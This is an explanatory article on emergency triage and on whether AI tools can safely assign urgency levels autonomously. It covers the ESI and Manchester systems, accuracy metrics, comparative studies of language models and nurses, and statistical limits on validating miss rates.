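# Autonomous AI triage in emergency medicine: why it is rare and what would justify it

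## What is emergency triage, and how much of it does AI decide today?

Emergency triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide who gets care first. It happens wherever patients outnumber the people who can treat them, including in emergency call centres, in ambulances, at emergency department entrances and at disaster scenes. In a typical hospital, a nurse triages patients soon after they arrive and gives each patient one of five urgency categories, or acuity levels. The level largely determines the patient's place in the queue.

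Artificial intelligence is used in triage mainly to collect information or propose a triage level. Autonomous triage, in which the software's output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case, is far rarer.

### From the phone call to the hospital door

Suppose a 58-year-old woman feels tightness in her chest at home and calls the emergency number. The call-taker cannot see her, so he follows a script, asking whether she is awake, whether she is breathing normally and whether the pain spreads. Her answers determine the call's priority class, which sets how fast an ambulance comes and what kind of crew is in it.

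The crew then make their own triage decision. They check her pulse, blood pressure and breathing, record an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and decide where to take her and how fast. If the tracing shows a major heart attack, they can alert the hospital's catheterization laboratory, where cardiologists reopen blocked arteries, and she may spend almost no time in the emergency department. Most heart attack patients miss this faster route because they don't come by ambulance. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,534 people with this kind of heart attack at 21 Californian hospitals, and only 34% had come by ambulance.

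Suppose that her tracing is unclear. She reaches the triage desk, and a nurse assesses her afresh.

### How a nurse arrives at a level

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts patients from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Two emergency physicians devised it in 1998, and 94% of US emergency departments now use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse asks up to four questions in a fixed order and needs only the first one or two for the sickest patients.

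A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube, a defibrillator shock or a blood transfusion, is level 1. The woman would be level 1 if she had a systolic blood pressure of 80 and signs that too little blood was reaching her organs. The nurse would not delay her care to take a full set of vital signs.

If she is stable, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused, and whether she is in severe pain or distress. Active chest pain that might come from a blocked coronary artery is one of the handbook's examples of a high-risk situation, so the woman gets level 2. An ECG within ten minutes can help, and an abnormal one means level 2. This step takes a good deal of judgment, because some heart patients have nausea or fatigue and no chest pain. The handbook advises nurses to pay particular attention to women. It also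 cites research that found nurses' accuracy at this step to be about 43%.

The answer to both questions might be no for a young man whose chest is sore after a day of lifting boxes. The nurse then predicts how many kinds of resources the department will use for him. None makes him level 5, one makes him level 4, and two or more make him level 3. Two blood tests count as one resource because they are the same kind, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches don't count as resources.

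The nurse considers vital signs last. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% means the nurse must reconsider the young man's priority and may raise it.

The main alternative is the Manchester Triage System, which British hospitals and many others in Europe use. The nurse picks a flowchart for the patient's complaint and checks for warning signs, starting with the most dangerous. The first sign that applies determines which of five categories the patient is put in. Each category has a target time for seeing a clinician, which the ESI does not set.

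Neither scale produces a diagnosis. The woman would get level 2, meaning that she should not wait, whether the cause turned out to be a heart attack, a tear in the aorta or something harmless. The level also doesn't record how ill a patient proves to be. Someone with a drug overdose can correctly be level 1 on arrival, then respond to an antidote and go home. Treatment is a further step, although a hospital can arrange for some care to start regardless of the level. All 21 hospitals in the 2025 study had a rule that let triage nurses start an ECG themselves, so heart attack patients whom the researchers classed as undertriaged had their ECG ordered about as quickly as the others, typically within five minutes. There was no equivalent rule for patients with a torn aorta, and among them a level that was too low was associated with later scans.

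### Counting the errors

Undertriage means giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a higher one. To measure either, researchers must define which patients really were urgent. Many use some version of the term "critical patient", meaning one who turns out to need intensive care or an immediate life-saving intervention, or who dies soon after arrival. The table shows an invented group of 100 patients, 10 of them critical.

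| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical patients | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other patients | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of critical patients who get a flag, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other patients who don't get one, here 72 of 90, also 80%. The two critical patients without a flag were undertriaged, and the 18 other patients with a flag were overtriaged. The two missed patients are 2% of all patients but 20% of the critical ones, and a hospital could truthfully publish either number.

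Many AI models give each patient a risk score instead of a flag. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve) for these models, which is the probability that the model ranks a random critical patient above a random non-critical one. The group in the table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. A model that ranks 810 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.90, while random ranking would score 0.5. The AUC does not determine the cut-off between urgent and not urgent, so someone has to choose it. A lower cut-off catches more critical patients but also flags more non-critical ones.

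### Four degrees of autonomy

Software at the triage desk can have anything from no say in the level to the only say.

In its most limited role, AI only informs the nurse. The woman with chest pain types her symptoms and medicines into a tablet, and the nurse reads the summary and picks the triage level. In the next role up, AI recommends a level. The screen proposes level 2, and nothing happens until the nurse accepts or changes it. This is called decision support with a human in the loop.

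Under human supervision, the software assigns level 2 and immediately moves the woman up the queue, while a nurse watches the whole waiting room on a board and can step in. Under full autonomy, the software moves her up the queue and nobody has the job of checking the decision, so the first clinician to consider her case is the one who eventually calls her in.

Both of these last arrangements are autonomous triage, because the level takes effect before anyone has approved it. How much that matters depends on whether the software sets the urgency too high or too low. If it wrongly puts the woman at level 1, staff rush to her and discover the error within a minute, but if it wrongly puts her at level 5, a supervisor has to notice one quiet patient among forty. The strictest test of autonomy is therefore whether a hospital lets software lower a patient's urgency, or set a low one, without a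 clinician agreeing.

### Where the tools are now

Symptom checkers already tell people at home how urgently they need care, without a clinician approving the advice. In that sense they are autonomous, though users can ignore them. In *Patients' self-triage for unscheduled urgent care*, a preliminary evaluation of a Belgian platform, 68.4% of 750 urgency classifications were appropriate, 9.2% were too low and 22.4% were too high.

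AI tools monitor emergency calls and alert the call-taker to a probable cardiac arrest, but a person still decides what help to send. In ambulances, ECG machines have long printed an automatic interpretation for the crew or a hospital doctor to confirm. Robots and drones that assess casualties at disaster scenes are still in trials.

The widest range of triage products is for use at the hospital entrance, and many of them handle data entry. *The use of kiosks to improve triage efficiency in the emergency department*, a 2023 review, reports that triage at St John of God Midland Hospital in Australia takes nine to ten minutes, against a national standard of five, and that nurses spend about 40% of that time entering data. Check-in kiosks and speech software are meant to reduce this work. They give the nurse information but do not make the triage decision. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based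 Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a South Korean speech system that cut documentation time by 19%.

Tools that recommend a level exist too, among them TriageGO in the United States, but little has been published about their use. Abdalhalim's team found only six studies that met their criteria, nearly all of pilots or prototypes. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) selected eight studies from 393 search results, and most of the eight tested models on old records. Their review too treats AI as support for nurses.

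The closest thing to software that assigns triage levels by itself is eTriage, a tablet system that the British company eConsult sells to emergency departments. Patients answer branching questions modelled on the Manchester system, and the software sorts them into five priority groups. According to eConsult's *eTriage benefits for Emergency Departments*, the system "automatically triages patients based on clinical need", handles more than 80% of walk-in patients this way, and lets hospitals redirect less urgent patients to other services early. The company does not say there whether a nurse must confirm each level.

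Other descriptions suggest that eTriage recommends a priority rather than deciding it. eConsult's *Urgent Care features* calls the priority score "indicative". eConsult's *What is eTriage?* reports that nurses' triage assessments at Homerton, a London hospital, became 14% shorter, so nurses were evidently still doing them. *Safety and Efficacy of Digital Check-in and Triage Kiosks in Emergency Departments* (Lammila-Escalera, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) calls the five groups "suggested" and refers to kiosk scores that a nurse or other clinician validates. On balance, eTriage belongs with the tools that recommend, though it is unclear how strictly each hospital requires a clinician to check the score.

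A nurse's check of the kiosk's triage level makes a large difference to the queue. Lammila-Escalera and colleagues found two studies that compared kiosks' levels with nurses', one of eTriage and one of a Canadian tablet questionnaire. Kiosk and nurse agreed on only 31% and 27% of patients respectively. The kiosks chose a more urgent level for 59% and 65%, and a less urgent one for 10% and 8%. The nurses may have been in error, so these disagreements do not show that the kiosks were wrong. But without the nurse's check, about six patients in ten would have had a higher priority, which would make the queue much less useful for deciding whom to treat first.

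Full self-triage could also be unfair. A 2024 usability study, *Use of Mobile Technologies to Streamline Pretriage Patient Flow*, raises the concern that younger patients who are good with computers would jump ahead of older and frailer ones. It also reports no evidence that kiosks can completely replace triage nurses.

A search found no emergency department that lets software assign or lower an acuity level without a clinician, but the search was too brief to show that none exists.

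### How often people get it wrong

Nurses using the ESI make many errors, so software does not have to be perfect to improve on them. The largest count of these errors is in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5.3 million adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California between 2016 and 2020. A panel of five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules for judging each assigned level by what happened to the patient afterwards. For example, a patient at level 3 who went on to need a ventilator counted as undertriaged, and a patient at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two kinds of resources counted as overtriaged. The researchers then applied the rules to the electronic records.

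By this measure nurses mistriaged 32.2% of all patients, rating urgency too low for 3.3% and too high for 28.9%. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, however, nurses put only 65.9% at level 1 or 2, so they missed about a third. Specificity was 83.4%. The missed cases included a stroke patient at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving treatment and patients in septic shock at level 3.

Undertriage rates differed threefold between hospitals, and Black patients were 18.5% more likely to be undertriaged than white patients after adjustment for other factors.

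Some of these errors are debatable because the rules use information the nurse didn't have at triage. For example, the handbook puts an actively suicidal patient at level 2. If that patient then needs a long conversation and one set of blood tests, the visit can count as overtriage even though the nurse followed the handbook. Sax and colleagues also made a stricter count of what they call meaningful errors, such as a level 3 patient who needed a critical intervention or a level 2 patient who needed no resources. These occurred in about 8% of visits, compared with one in three under the broader count.

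The number of patients counted as undertriaged depends on the definition. Sax and colleagues (2025) classed 36.7% of 5,929 patients with a heart attack, a torn aorta or bleeding around the brain as undertriaged, although only 20.8% had been assigned level 3 or below. Under the study's rules, a heart attack patient who reached the catheterization laboratory within an hour should have been level 1. The Emergency Nurses Association, however, does not count catheterization as a life-saving intervention if the patient's circulation is stable. The study would therefore class our stable patient with chest pain as undertriaged if a nurse gave her level 2, even though that level is correct under the association's handbook.

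The results are worse for children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers about a million visits to the same hospitals and reports that 34.1% were triaged correctly, 58.5% were overtriaged and 7.4% were undertriaged. The triage level is wrong in two-thirds of children's visits for mental or behavioral health problems, according to Lurie Children's Hospital's *ER Triage for Children’s Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias*.

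Sax and colleagues note that earlier studies of the ESI found mistriage rates between 12% and 45%, depending on the definition. One Chinese hospital in the review by Abdalhalim and colleagues had a rate of 1.2% under its traditional system, which is so low that it is almost certainly not measuring the same thing. The Kaiser studies predate version 5 of the ESI, which the nurses' association released in 2023 with changes meant to help nurses recognise level 2 patients, so the error rate under version 5 may differ.

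In *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) cite a narrower range of 14.5% to 33% and argue that the field has no agreed way to measure triage accuracy. They plan to place trained experts beside the triage staff of seven Swiss emergency departments to assess each triage level as staff assign it, then use the data to build an AI decision-support tool. They expect final results in 2029.

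## How accurate is AI triage compared with nurses and doctors?

When tested on old hospital records, AI models usually identify patients who will need critical care better than nurses' triage levels do. Their advantage is less certain when they have to assign each patient a triage level, and few studies have properly tested them on patients who belong at level 1.

### Ranking patients by risk

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage from 2010 to 2025. Only four were similar enough to combine. In each, a model used information available at triage to predict which adult emergency patients would need critical care or deteriorate. The combined AUC was 0.874, so the average model ranked a critical patient above a non-critical one about 87% of the time.

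The four studies also calculated an AUC for conventional triage. It ranged from 0.740 to 0.797, compared with 0.860 to 0.894 for the models, an average gap of about 0.10. Some of that gap arises because a risk score has more possible values than a five-level scale. If a nurse puts a critical patient and a non-critical one both at level 3, the AUC counts the pair as half right, even though the nurse may not have misjudged either patient. A model's score will nearly always separate the two, which can be useful because staff still have to decide which level 3 patient to see first.

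Results also vary between hospitals. Ashour and colleagues calculated that the AUC of a similar model in a new setting would probably fall between 0.803 and 0.922 (the prediction interval). A model at the bottom of that range would barely beat the best conventional score. All four studies date from 2018 to 2021, and only one of the 14 prediction-model studies in the whole review had a low risk of bias. Just two studies covered children, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.99.

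### Why a high AUC is not enough

Two models with the same AUC can perform very differently at the cut-off that a hospital chooses.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are critical. Model A's scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for critical patients and one for the rest. Model B ranks three-quarters of the critical patients above everyone else but does no better than chance on the remaining quarter, perhaps because their vital signs look normal. Both models have an AUC of about 0.87. The table shows roughly how many non-critical patients each would flag.

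| Critical patients the hospital wants to catch | False alarms from model A | False alarms from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 375 of 500 (75%) | 1,600 | 0 |
| 425 of 500 (85%) | 2,700 | 3,800 |
| 475 of 500 (95%) | 4,800 | 7,600 |

Model B suits a hospital that accepts catching three-quarters of its critical patients. To catch 95% of them, the model must also flag 80% of non-critical patients, which makes it almost useless for deciding whom to treat first. A hospital can't tell from the AUC which kind of model it is buying.

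A few studies in the review reported sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off. From these, Ashour and colleagues estimated that for every 10,000 visits, AI might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical patients but wrongly flag 45 to 120 more non-critical patients as urgent. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, that is three or four more wrongly flagged patients for each extra critical patient found.

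The projected gain is modest. When a study did not report how many patients were critical, the reviewers typically assumed 5% to 10%. At 5%, 500 of 10,000 patients would be critical, and AI would catch an extra 2% to 8% of those 500. In the Kaiser study of 5.3 million visits, nurses missed about a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention. At that rate, nurses would miss about 170 of the 500, and AI would still miss most of those. The reviewers present these numbers as an illustration that depends on their assumptions, and no hospital has observed these effects.

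### Diagnosis is a different task

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of AI with emergency doctors, but it did not test triage. It compared doctors with OpenAI's o1, a large language model (LLM), which is a model that is trained on text and can read notes and answer in prose. *Science* published the study in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman".

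One of its experiments used real patients, randomly selected from those who had come to the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and had then been admitted to the hospital. o1 and two internal medicine physicians read each patient's written record as it stood at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and mostly said they couldn't tell whether a list came from the model or a physician.

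The published results cover 76 patients, according to the medical reference service epocrates. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one at triage in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the two physicians. These percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 patients, so chance could account for much of the gap. The gap also shrank as more information was added to the patients' records. In the preprint, which covered 79 patients, o1 led the better physician by 11 percentage points at triage and by 4 at admission.

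None of this measures how well o1 would assign an acuity level, because the text it received included the nurse's level. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the experiment could not test whether o1 would recognise someone who could safely wait. o1 was compared with doctors who were not emergency physicians, and it was not compared with triage nurses. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim that AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He said the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis.

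Another experiment in the study comes closer to what a triage nurse needs. It used 18 teaching cases and measured how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list at the triage stage. An early version of o1 typically named 92% of them, which was not significantly better than attending physicians or trainees. The model's clearest advantage in the study was in finding the right diagnosis.

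OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, 16 months before *Science* published the results. Tests of triage itself have used somewhat newer models, but none of the models described below was released in 2026.

### Asking a language model for a triage level

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where emergency physicians assign the ESI level. The researchers measured the LLMs' agreement with these physicians by weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Large disagreements lower kappa much more than small ones.

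No model came near the physicians' levels. DeepSeek v3.1 did best, with a kappa of 0.467, and GPT-5 in its "instant" mode did worst, with 0.176. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had. They also had trouble using severity to decide where to send patients. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at picking the right clinic overall, but it did poorly at identifying patients for the shock room and often chose internal medicine instead.

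The test probably understates what these models can do, because the researchers gave all seven the same fixed prompt through their ordinary public interfaces and asked for the triage level, clinic and admission decision at once.

A more careful set-up produced much better results in Hong Kong. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a system built around DeepSeek-V3. The system summarises the nurse's note, selects up to two relevant sections of the Hong Kong triage guideline and finds similar patients among 3,000 past visits. The model then makes three provisional recommendations, one from its own risk assessment, one from the guideline and one from the past cases, and reconciles them into a single triage level. This takes about a minute per patient.

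Wong and Wong tested the system on 236 patients from one hospital. Two senior nurses independently assigned a reference level from the triage notes, and a third settled their disagreements. The system's kappa against this reference was 0.902, slightly above the 0.887 between the two nurses. It matched the reference level for 80% of patients, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3 without the look-up step.

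The Hong Kong study also compared the system with the nurses who had originally triaged the patients, judging both by what happened to the patients afterwards. Among 130 patients whose illness took a serious course, the system gave a suitably urgent level to 124 (95.4%) and the nurses to 117 (90.0%), and the system raised no more false alarms than the nurses. This is one of the better results for AI triage because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the right level. But the difference is only seven patients at a single hospital. The 130 were also more than half of the 226 patients with follow-up, so "serious" here is a much broader category than "critical" in other studies.

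Even without the look-up step, DeepSeek scored 0.801 in Hong Kong, compared with 0.467 for a slightly newer version in Thessaloniki. One likely reason is that the Hong Kong reference nurses worked only from the written notes, as the model did, while the Thessaloniki physicians saw the patients in person. A model that works from text misses signs such as grey skin and sweating unless a nurse has written them down.

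### Training a model on a hospital's own patients

Researchers can also train a model on past triage decisions, but it is not clear which type of model works best. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) compared three types at Lille University Hospital in France. The researchers recorded triage interviews, and three senior emergency physicians agreed on the correct level for each patient. The best model combined a French language model with decision trees and matched the physicians' level for 90.0% of patients. An older text-analysis model and a newer experimental design did worse, and the hospital's nurses did worst.

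The 90% figure is not reliable. The researchers had usable recordings for only 657 of 73,236 visits, all made by fewer than ten volunteer nurses, and they suspect that nurses found it easier to record in calmer moments. The model also overfitted, meaning it learned the details of its training patients instead of general patterns. It was right for every patient in the training data, which made up 80% of the total, but for only half of the rest. Combining the two groups gives exactly 90%, so the headline figure may include patients whose correct level the model had already seen.

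In Lille the model built on a language model performed best, but in a study of children in Seoul a language model did worse than XGBoost, a standard method that builds decision trees from tabular data such as age and vital signs. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared XGBoost with a small LLM trained on triage records. On 14,832 test visits, XGBoost matched the nurse's triage level 69.4% of the time and the LLM 58.6%.

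The researchers trained the LLM to be cautious by penalising undertriage more than overtriage. This had some effect, as the LLM put 6.6% of level 2 children at level 4 or 5, compared with 9.8% for XGBoost. But it also overtriaged 26.6% of all children, compared with 14.5% for XGBoost.

### The patients at level 1

The Seoul results were much worse for the sickest children. Nurses had put 251 of the test patients at level 1. The LLM also put 38.2% of them at level 1, and XGBoost put 52.2% there. The LLM put most of the children it missed at level 2 or 3, and each model put four of the 251 at level 4 or 5.

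Overall accuracy hides this weakness because few patients are at level 1. They made up 1.7% of the Seoul test group, so a model could miss all of them and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. A program that put every child at level 3 would have recognised no emergencies, yet it would have been within one level of the nurse 93% of the time.

The same thing happened with the newest commercial models in any of these tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) tested both on records from a large US hospital database. Sonnet 4.5 chose the exact ESI level for 62.7% of patients, a reasonable score compared with the other models. But it identified none of the 33 level 1 patients, rating 30 as level 2 and three as level 3. Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, identified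 eight of the 33 after the researchers trained it on similar records.

These errors are less alarming than they first appear, because a patient at level 2 should still get care quickly and staff can recognise someone whose heart has stopped without software. The results also don't show that nurses are better than AI at recognising level 1 patients. The Seoul study treated the nurses' own levels as the correct answers, and the US study used the levels on record, so the people who assigned those levels could not be marked wrong. When researchers judge triage by what happens to patients, as in the four pooled studies and in Hong Kong, AI tends to do better.

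The larger problem is that most of these tests contain very few of the sickest patients. The Lille sample had four patients at level 1, and only one of them was in the test set. Zhang and colleagues excluded patients recorded as having died. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a small model that agreed with nurses' levels for children more often than GPT-4o did. But they left out children who had gone straight to a treatment room or whom an ambulance crew had announced in advance, which removed most of those at level 1. This is reasonable if the software is only meant for patients who reach the triage desk, but the result is then little evidence of how it would handle a child in immediate danger.

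The US test included only 33 level 1 patients, so even if a model had recognised all of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The evidence that AI ranks patients well on average is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it recognises the sickest. The Seoul test gives a firmer estimate because it included 251 level 1 patients, and both models missed about half or more of them.

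## Why do good test results not settle the matter?

A triage model can outperform nurses on old records and still be unsafe to use alone. This is because there is no reliable standard for correct triage, old records leave out information, hospitals differ widely, and few patients are critically ill.

### No agreed answer key

No gold standard shows whether a nurse rated a given patient's urgency too high or too low, as Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. They cite studies in which human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61 to 0.81, well short of complete agreement. Most researchers therefore use a substitute for the right answer, either the level the nurse recorded or what happened to the patient later.

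A model trained on the urgency levels that nurses assigned learns their mistakes too. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite research showing that women with a blocked or narrowed coronary artery tend to get less urgent levels than men. Suppose that 100 women come to a hospital with heart attacks that cause mainly nausea. Nurses correctly put 70 at level 2 and wrongly put 30 at level 3, which is less urgent. A model that copies the nurses perfectly scores 100% against the recorded levels but leaves 30 women waiting longer than they should. A better model that puts all 100 at level 2 scores only 70%. Adding more records from the same nurses would not help, because the new records would contain the same mistake.

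Using outcomes avoids this problem but creates another, because prompt treatment often prevents the outcome. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a severe asthma attack, and 20 of them would need a ventilator if they all waited an hour. The nurses recognise the attacks and treatment starts within minutes, so only two need a ventilator. A model trained on these records predicts a 2% risk for such patients and may rank them below older patients with a fever, of whom 5% go to intensive care. But the 2% applies only to asthma patients who are treated at once. If the hospital follows the model's ranking and makes them wait, their risk rises towards 20%.

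Researchers can reduce this problem by counting urgent treatment as an outcome, so that a patient who needed rapid help counts as critical even if she recovers and goes home. The label then depends on whether staff noticed that she needed help. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. It tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If staff and software both missed a septic patient, the study would count her as not having sepsis and score the software's failure to alert as correct.

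An outcome can also reflect access to care instead of illness. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used American algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as lower risk. Admission to intensive care could mislead a triage model in the same way if some patients are less likely to get a bed.

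### What an old record leaves out

Most triage studies test models on stored records rather than live patients, so the models get only the information that a nurse chose to ask about, measure and write down.

Records can also make the test too easy. Nurses don't stop to take full vital signs from level 1 patients, so a model could learn that missing vital signs mean a patient is close to death. This shortcut would work well on old records and badly at a check-in kiosk, where a blood pressure reading may be missing because the cuff slipped.

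Test results can also mislead if the AI reads notes completed after triage. In a test described in UCSF's *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4 clinical notes from 10,000 pairs of patients, sampled from 251,000 adult emergency visits, and asked which patient in each pair was more urgent. Clinicians often finish such notes after examining the patient, so the notes can contain findings that were not available at triage. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, criticise an earlier triage test for using notes written after the fact.

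Software working alone would also have to collect the information itself. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compares two LLM tools that deal directly with patients, one that relies on a prompt and one that adds fixed rules. Two critical care doctors rated both on 40 cases, using a six-point scale. Each tool got its lowest mark for whether it asked enough questions, 5.2 for the prompt-based tool and 4.1 for the one with fixed rules. Neither mark is very low, but a test that gives the model a finished note doesn't measure this skill.

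Patients and relatives can also mislead software in ways that tests based on nurses' notes would miss. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. When friends or family played down the symptoms in a borderline case, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were about 12 times as high, with a plausible range of about 4 to 37 times. A triage nurse can ignore a husband who says "it's only indigestion" and leave the remark out of her note, so a test using that note would not show whether the remark would mislead the model.

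### The same software in another hospital

Triage studies rarely include external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods that did not supply its training data. None of the six studies reviewed by Abdalhalim and colleagues reported any, and Ashour and colleagues list its absence among the main weaknesses of the prediction models they reviewed. New studies still appear without it, such as *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which uses data from 1,842 patients at a single hospital in China.

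A model that tests well at one hospital can fail at another because the patients are different, or because staff record the same things differently. Researchers call this dataset shift. It can also happen over time within one hospital. For example, a model trained on triage levels that nurses assigned under version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) would still reproduce version 4 levels after the hospital moved to version 5.

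The best-known warning comes from the first sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Outside researchers then tested it, most famously in 2021, and the results were often poor. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for these tests, so at worst the model did slightly worse than guessing. One possible reason is that it used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little.

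Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It outperformed the first version in all four. The table shows the results for each system with the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
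|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The AUCs are good, but the alert scores differ widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. So a hospital also needs to know a model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match how often the event occurs. Ashour and colleagues found that triage studies often leave calibration out.

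The sepsis results are also less relevant to triage than they seem. The software's scores vary too much in the first hour when there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and they are the ones a triage nurse would most need to recognise.

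*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the AUCs of Epic's other prediction tools were also lower in outside tests than the company's own figures, and that they varied widely. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first sepsis model, according to Wong and colleagues, although a better one had been available for almost three years.

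Large language models (LLMs) may transfer to new hospitals better than conventional machine learning models do. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs performed better than conventional models when data were missing or patients differed from those in the training set. LLMs are therefore promising for hospitals without enough data to train their own model, though each hospital would still have to test the LLM on its own patients.

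### Ruling out a rare miss

Suppose a hospital tests its software on 100 critical patients and the software misses none. The true miss rate could still be well above zero, because the hospital may have been lucky.

A short calculation shows how far above zero it could be. If the software misses a share *p* of critical patients, its chance of getting one patient right is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting *n* patients right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, researchers rule out any value of *p* that would make such a perfect run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

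(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 critical patients without a miss, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. To show that it is below 1%, the hospital needs 300 critical patients without a miss.

Most arrivals are not critical, so the hospital needs far more patients overall than critical ones. If 3% of arrivals are critical, finding 300 critical patients takes about 10,000 arrivals. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 critical patients, or about 100,000 arrivals. These numbers rise if the software misses even one critical patient.

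| Misses during the test | Critical patients needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Arrivals needed | Arrivals needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 21,000 | 210,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 35,000 | 350,000 |

Some studies are large enough to estimate an AI's miss rate precisely. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, a review of AI in emergency departments, covers studies with from about 2,000 to more than 2.6 million patients. If 3% of patients are critical, the smallest study would contain about 60 critical patients, and even if the AI caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. The largest would contain about 78,000 critical patients.

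Even a huge set of old records can't prove a very low miss rate if the labels showing which patients were critical are unreliable. To show that software misses fewer than one critical patient in 1,000, researchers need labels with an even lower error rate. Experts can't provide these if they disagree about triage levels as often as published studies suggest.

A miss rate below 1% is also much stricter than what hospitals achieve now, since nurses in the Kaiser study missed about a third of critical patients. If software cut that share by ten percentage points, a comparison with a few hundred critical patients in each group would probably detect the difference. The rule of three matters more for the worst errors, such as sending a patient in septic shock to the back of the queue. These should be rare under any competent triage, so measuring how often software makes them requires a very large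 test.

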